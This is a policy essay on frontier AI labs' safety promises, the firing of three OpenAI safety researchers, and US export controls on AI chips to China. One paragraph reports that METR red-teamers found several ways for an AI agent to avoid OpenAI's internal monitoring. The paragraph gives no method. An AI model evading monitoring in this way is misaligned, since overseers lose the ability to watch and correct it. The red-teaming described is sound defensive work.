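On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, in the Next Web, summarises the charge as warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers had counted more than 1,000 by 24 November.

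The statement is persuasive because Anthropic's own documents support much of it. Eight days earlier, the company had told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerating AI research. But although the signatories agreed that Anthropic doesn't live up to its words, they can't all have wanted it to pause, since they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster.

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei defends the strategy that the statement attacks. He argues that Anthropic can make the industry less risky than it would be without the company, and that its record supports this. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His argument and the statement make different comparisons,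 and Anthropic could be more careful than all its rivals and still not be safe.

At the same time, others were debating whether labs should stop unilaterally to raise awareness (SURA). The writer Scott Alexander opposed the idea in *Against SURA*, and the AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin criticised his reasoning. A lab that stopped would give up its influence on the frontier, but that sacrifice would be stronger evidence of its concern than any Risk Report. Nobody knows how governments would respond, because no leading lab has tried it.

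### OpenAI and its safety researchers

In July 2023, OpenAI said that it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote as he resigned that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

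On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

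Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages. Both accounts could be partly true if a researcher broke a confidentiality rule to tell an evaluator something it needed to know. The three also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because colleagues will see the risk of talking to evaluators more clearly than the details of the policy.

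Outside scrutiny had just proved useful at OpenAI. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published on 22 October, METR described three weeks of testing with deep access to the company's systems. The testers found several ways for an AI agent to avoid monitoring. They also discovered that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The company deserves credit for giving the testers access, but evaluators also depend on employees who will tell them where to look.

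The race to the top also depends on such people. Staff can reward a company for good practices only if they know what it really does and feel able to say so.

### Which promises lasted

The table compares what the companies promised with what they had done by December 2026.

| Commitment | What happened | What keeping it required |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards | Kept, after narrowing one requirement | More computing and some refused customers |
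| Anthropic: embedded evaluators | Begun | Sharing secrets with outsiders |
| Anthropic: a pause if safeguards were not ready | Made conditional on rivals in 2024, removed in 2026 | Possibly its place at the frontier |
| OpenAI: 20 percent of computing for one safety team | Reportedly never delivered | Computing that products could use |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind: stronger safeguards for dangerous models | Conditional on rivals | Possibly slower releases |

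Cost explains most of these differences better than legal force does, because none of the promises was legally enforceable when the companies made it. Companies kept the measures that were compatible with rapid development and attached conditions to those that might have halted it. Anthropic's six-week delay is the main exception, since it was expensive and no rule required it, but Anthropic chose the length itself and never promised the delay beforehand.

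Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still change or drop a commitment, but it must publish the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for legal requirements, so it can revise its more ambitious voluntary policy without necessarily changing what the state can enforce.

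Even where the penalty applies, it is small compared with the cost of waiting. If a month's delay would cost a lab $500 million, a $1 million fine equals 0.2% of that loss. A government power to keep unsafe models off the market, like a regulator's power to close a reactor, would affect the lab's decision far more. Several bills before Congress would grant that power, but none had become law by early December.

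## US export controls on AI chips

A waiting period ordered by Congress would hold back American labs but not Chinese ones. Since 2022, the United States has separately tried to slow Chinese labs by using export controls to keep the best AI chips from them. These controls, which forbid a sale abroad or require a licence for it, mainly affect Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips. Some supporters argue that the controls also make AI safer, because a country that is far enough ahead can slow down without losing its lead.

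### Two arguments for the same controls

The simpler argument is that the United States shouldn't sell the chips because China's armed forces and intelligence services could use them. On this argument, the controls succeed if China's military ends up weaker than it would have been without them, whatever American labs do in the meantime.

The safety argument for the controls depends on more assumptions. The controls have to lengthen the American lead, somebody has to use the extra months to slow American labs down, and the slower work has to make AI safer. If the labs race ahead anyway, the controls may still have helped protect Taiwan, but they won't have made the labs more cautious.

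The officials who created the controls mostly justified them on security grounds. Three weeks before the first major round, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. This replaced the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals. He wanted the lead for economic and military strength, not to gain time for safety research.

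In his 2024 speech, Sullivan described America's lead as one "that we want to extend" and warned that deploying AI too slowly could squander it. He also wanted the government to test the most advanced models before their release, partly because America couldn't lead the world if people didn't trust its systems. He was arguing that safety would help preserve the lead, not that the country should give up some of its lead to make AI safer.

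Dario Amodei's best-known essay on the controls, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, is also mainly about security. He was responding to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 had come close to the performance of American models at lower cost. He expected AI that was smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China could get millions of chips, it might concentrate on military uses and take a commanding lead. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would be alone at the frontier for a while, and might make their advantage last by using AI to build better AI. He wrote in a footnote that the goal was to keep authoritarian countries from "gaining military dominance".

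Amodei made the safety argument three months later, in the April 2025 essay that proposed using part of a lead to work on interpretability. He returned to it in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology* and added that a common legal framework could manage the race among companies in democracies. Such a framework matters because a year's lead over China belongs to the whole country. A single lab can't use that lead if another American company is only three months behind it.

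The two essays from 2025 are also hard to combine. If a country can make a temporary lead permanent by using AI to improve AI, every month of caution delays the moment when its advantage is secure. A government that wanted lasting dominance would then have a strong reason to hurry while it was ahead. (In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leader has no such reason, because it can use its lead only to be safer.)

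### From a ban to a 25 percent charge

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export controls, announced the first round on 7 October 2022. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) said the controls targeted high-end chips "used in military applications". The legal text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), gave military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses as the reasons. *US Imposes Additional Export Controls* (2022), by the law firm Covington, traced the new approach to Sullivan's speech.

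Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that it could still sell to China. BIS banned one of these, the H800, in October 2023, and Nvidia then offered the H20, which is poor at training models but good at running them.

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, shortly before leaving office. It set up a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries. Sullivan had previewed it as a way to protect the most advanced technology while helping friendly countries adopt AI. The rule would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models and set security standards for some foreign data centres. It was the closest the controls came to making safety a condition of getting chips.

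The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested against it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Officials said the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with countries it treated as second-tier.

The new administration reversed its own policy on the H20 in 2025. In April, officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, citing the risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July, they said they would grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained on CNBC that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

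The H20 was as useful in a supercomputer in August as in April. If the chip endangered national security, a payment to the Treasury wouldn't make it safer, and if it didn't, there was little reason to restrict it. A charge makes sense only if officials think the danger is real but small enough for the money to outweigh it. The charge put a price on something that had been off limits, as the fine for late pickup did at the day-care centres in Haifa.

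On 8 December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the much stronger H200, this time in return for 25 percent of the sales. The chip was at least a generation ahead of China's best technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025). Trump did not allow sales of Nvidia's newest line, Blackwell, and wrote on social media that the decision would "keep America's lead in AI".

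BIS put the decision into effect in January. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), an exporter has to show that the sale won't reduce the supply of chips to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the product. The laboratory checks the chip's performance and security, not the safety of any AI built with it. The exporter also doesn't have to show how much the sale would shorten the American lead.

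The US government collects the charge as a 25 percent import tariff, because American law forbids it to charge for export licences and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. CSIS's *Export Controls*, an article by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, explains that the chips travel from Taiwan to the United States, where the government collects the tariff, and then go on to China.

Few H200 chips reached China, because the Chinese government didn't want them. That January, Howell writes, Chinese customs officials told their agents that the chips were "not permitted" to enter, and the government told technology companies to stop ordering them. It later let a handful of companies import some, while informally encouraging them to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

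### Dominance through selling and through refusing to sell

Both sides in this dispute say they are protecting American dominance. In May 2025, a Commerce Department spokesperson promised to replace the diffusion rule with a simpler one that "ensures American AI dominance". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in January 2026 that H200 sales under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Ten months later, the Republican congressman John Moolenaar praised a new restriction because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

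They can all be sincere because they mean different things by dominance. Selling chips to China increases US dominance if that means most of the world's developers use American chips, but reduces it if that means the US has far more computing power than China.

Supporters of selling AI chips to China argue that sales could keep the country dependent on a supplier that Washington can cut off, because developers who write programs for Nvidia's chips find it difficult to switch. The sales also fund Nvidia's research and take business from Huawei, its main Chinese competitor. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that shortages have pushed Chinese engineers to use computing more efficiently, so the controls may be accelerating the progress they were meant to slow. Howell adds that the controls have spurred China to make its own chips. He also rejects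 the fear that H200 exports take chips from American customers, because Nvidia's newest products have separate supply chains.

Three experts argue against the sales in *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Chris McGuire calculates that the H200 was more than six times as powerful as the best American chip China could then buy, and better than any chip Huawei planned to make for at least two years. He considers it possible that Nvidia could export three million in a year, which could let China add at least three times as much domestic computing power that year as it otherwise would. Michael Horowitz points to research showing that China's military is seeking Nvidia chips, and Zongyuan Zoe Liu argues that China buys foreign chips now to learn to do without them.

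McGuire's figures also weaken the claim that selling would slow Huawei. Huawei can make only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia produces each year, and its own plans showed the next year's chips performing worse than its current best. Because Huawei can't make enough chips for its customers, it loses little when some of them buy elsewhere.

China's leaders evidently thought that importing the H200 would hold back domestic chipmakers, so they took the danger of dependence as seriously as Lutnick did. They limited purchases for that reason, and Washington can't use chip sales to make China dependent if China refuses to buy the chips.

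### Chips outside China

The controls had a large gap, because a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them in another country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to close it. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide it have 90 days to get a licence.

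Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of a standard measure of processing performance. An H200 rates a little under 16,000, so the rule covers more than about 760 H200s. By comparison, DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips of that generation or its weaker variants at the start of 2025. Linked data centres count together, so a provider can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between them.

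BIS again cited security risks, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation. It exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, because they don't pose the same threat. In its announcement, BIS (2026) also committed the United States to promoting "the global adoption of American technology". The rule formally repeals the diffusion rule and requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

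Smuggling is the other gap in the controls. In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, suggests he may have underestimated them. McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Megaspeed was able to buy billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without a licence because on paper it was not Chinese. It had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. Investigators are trying to establish whether it was a front for Chinese owners and how many chips it diverted to China.

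Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate on 3 December that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He did not tell senators how many chips it had received. Without that number, nobody can say exactly how much computing power the controls have kept from China.

### How long the lead is

Trump says America is ahead "by a lot". Published estimates put the lead at several months. In January 2025, Amodei judged DeepSeek's model close to American models 7 to 10 months older. A year later, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had been 7 months behind the best American ones on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

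The American lead over Chinese labs in late 2026 depends on which models and which qualities one compares. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro almost matched Claude Opus 5.5 on computer tasks but was far easier to hijack. Comparisons of public models also leave out American labs' stronger, unreleased ones. But once an American model is public, Chinese labs can train on its answers, which narrows the gap without extra chips for the original research.

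It is even harder to tell how much of the lead comes from the controls. American labs had more money and an earlier start, so they might have stayed ahead without the controls. Amodei himself wrote that DeepSeek's computing resources in early 2025 were not substantially more constrained than those of American companies. He estimated that DeepSeek had a third to a half as many chips as the major American labs, and he expected the controls to widen that gap with later generations of chips.

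His figures allow a rough conversion from chips to time. He guessed that better methods were cutting the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 4 each year. A lab with half as much computing as its rival can therefore reach the same level once the requirement has halved, which takes six months. In general, if a lab has 1/*k* of its rival's computing and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the delay in months is

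12 × log *k* / log *r*.

| Computing available to the lab behind | Delay if methods improve 4-fold a year | Delay if they improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| A half | 6 months | 4 months |
| A third | 10 months | 6 months |
| A tenth | 20 months | 12 months |

On these assumptions, a lab with a half to a third of its rival's chips would be 6 to 10 months behind, about where Amodei placed DeepSeek. The match may be a coincidence, because labs don't use all their chips to train one model, and the formula assumes that both labs discover or copy better methods at the same rate. But the formula shows why a chip ban can delay a rival less as research speeds up. A rival with a tenth of the computing power would be 20 months behind if methods improve 4-fold a year, but only 12 months behind if they improve 10-fold.

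The strongest evidence that chips matter comes from China, where the heads of the government and of DeepSeek have both named the shortage of American chips as a constraint on Chinese AI. In November 2026, the Business Times cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all its overseas chips (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). If that is right, the controls had been delaying Moonshot much less than they could have, because it could rent chips overseas that it couldn't buy.

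### Whether anyone spent the lead on caution

Four years of export controls have given the United States several chances to use its lead in the way Amodei described, but Trump drew the opposite conclusion from being ahead. In late September 2026, after leading AI companies had called for a slower pace, he told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes". He said that people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

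Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, also opposed a pause, saying "We'll lose the race to China," according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Both he and Trump cited the US lead as a reason not to slow down, but Johnson thought it was in danger while Trump thought it was large, so a longer lead would answer Johnson's objection but not Trump's.

After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced one modest agreement, a channel for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that they planned a follow-up exchange for November. Xi said at the summit that AI should always remain under human control. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts even Xi's position with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is".

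On 29 September, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because America was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way. After meeting the heads of the big AI companies later that day, he rejected both a slowdown and cooperation with China on safety, according to Gillund's *Trump avviser KI-samarbeid* (2026) in the Norwegian newspaper *Klassekampen*. The Star was still reporting the refusal on 2 October, in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

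A country with a comfortable lead could slow down alone, which is partly what the lead is supposed to allow, so refusing to cooperate with a rival doesn't by itself contradict the safety argument. Trump's refusal counts against the argument because he also rejected slowing down. That is one president's decision, though, and another might use the same lead differently. Sullivan had combined chip controls with talks on AI risk in Geneva in 2024. After leaving office, he described Biden's approach on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution as "compete like hell" while intensively managing the competition.

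An executive order of June 2026 comes closest of any federal measure to using up any of the lead. It asks developers to let the government review their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Thirty days is about a seventh of a 7-month lead, but the review is voluntary, and developers can continue other work while it takes place.

Companies have done a little more. By Amodei's reasoning, Anthropic could delay training its next model by at least six weeks partly because Chinese labs were still behind. When he called for a slower pace in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. He would presumably have found a delay harder to justify if they had already caught up. This is the best evidence that a lead can allow a company to be more cautious, but it amounts to weeks at a single company, and its American rivals were free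 to use that time to catch up.

Supporters of the controls could reply that it is too early to judge. Amodei wanted to use the lead for safety just before the most powerful systems arrived, and a government might become more cautious once the danger was obvious. But the temptation to turn the lead into lasting dominance would also be strongest then.

### The bills before Congress

Congress is close to making parts of the controls harder for a president to relax. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three export control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected that they threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senate Democrats also pressed Trump over the controls during Xi's visit (Roll Call, 2026, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed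 Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach the three measures. Faisal describes what they would do:

- **AI Overwatch Act:** bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restricts remote use of advanced chips by Chinese companies, and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
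- **Chip Security Act:** obliges the Commerce Department to set rules for keeping track of exported advanced chips, through either their location or inventory checks.
- **MATCH Act:** restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands, and gives allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules.

None of the three measures was law by 5 December, but McGuire expected Congress to pass them all by the end of the year. Nvidia had helped to defeat a similar proposal in 2025. At the December hearing, one of the senators behind the new measures complained that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and now said it was in favour.

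The AI Overwatch Act would leave the H200 open to case-by-case licensing, so a president could still approve sales to China of chips that are one generation behind. The MATCH Act may do more to preserve the lead, because Huawei's main difficulty is making enough chips, which it can't easily do without foreign machines.

All three measures cover chips and chipmaking equipment, and none restricts how American labs use the extra time. Separate bills would let the government block dangerous American models, and one discussion draft would let it limit how fast capabilities grow. Those proposals had not been attached to the defence bill, and the Congress that takes office in January may have to decide whether to pursue them.
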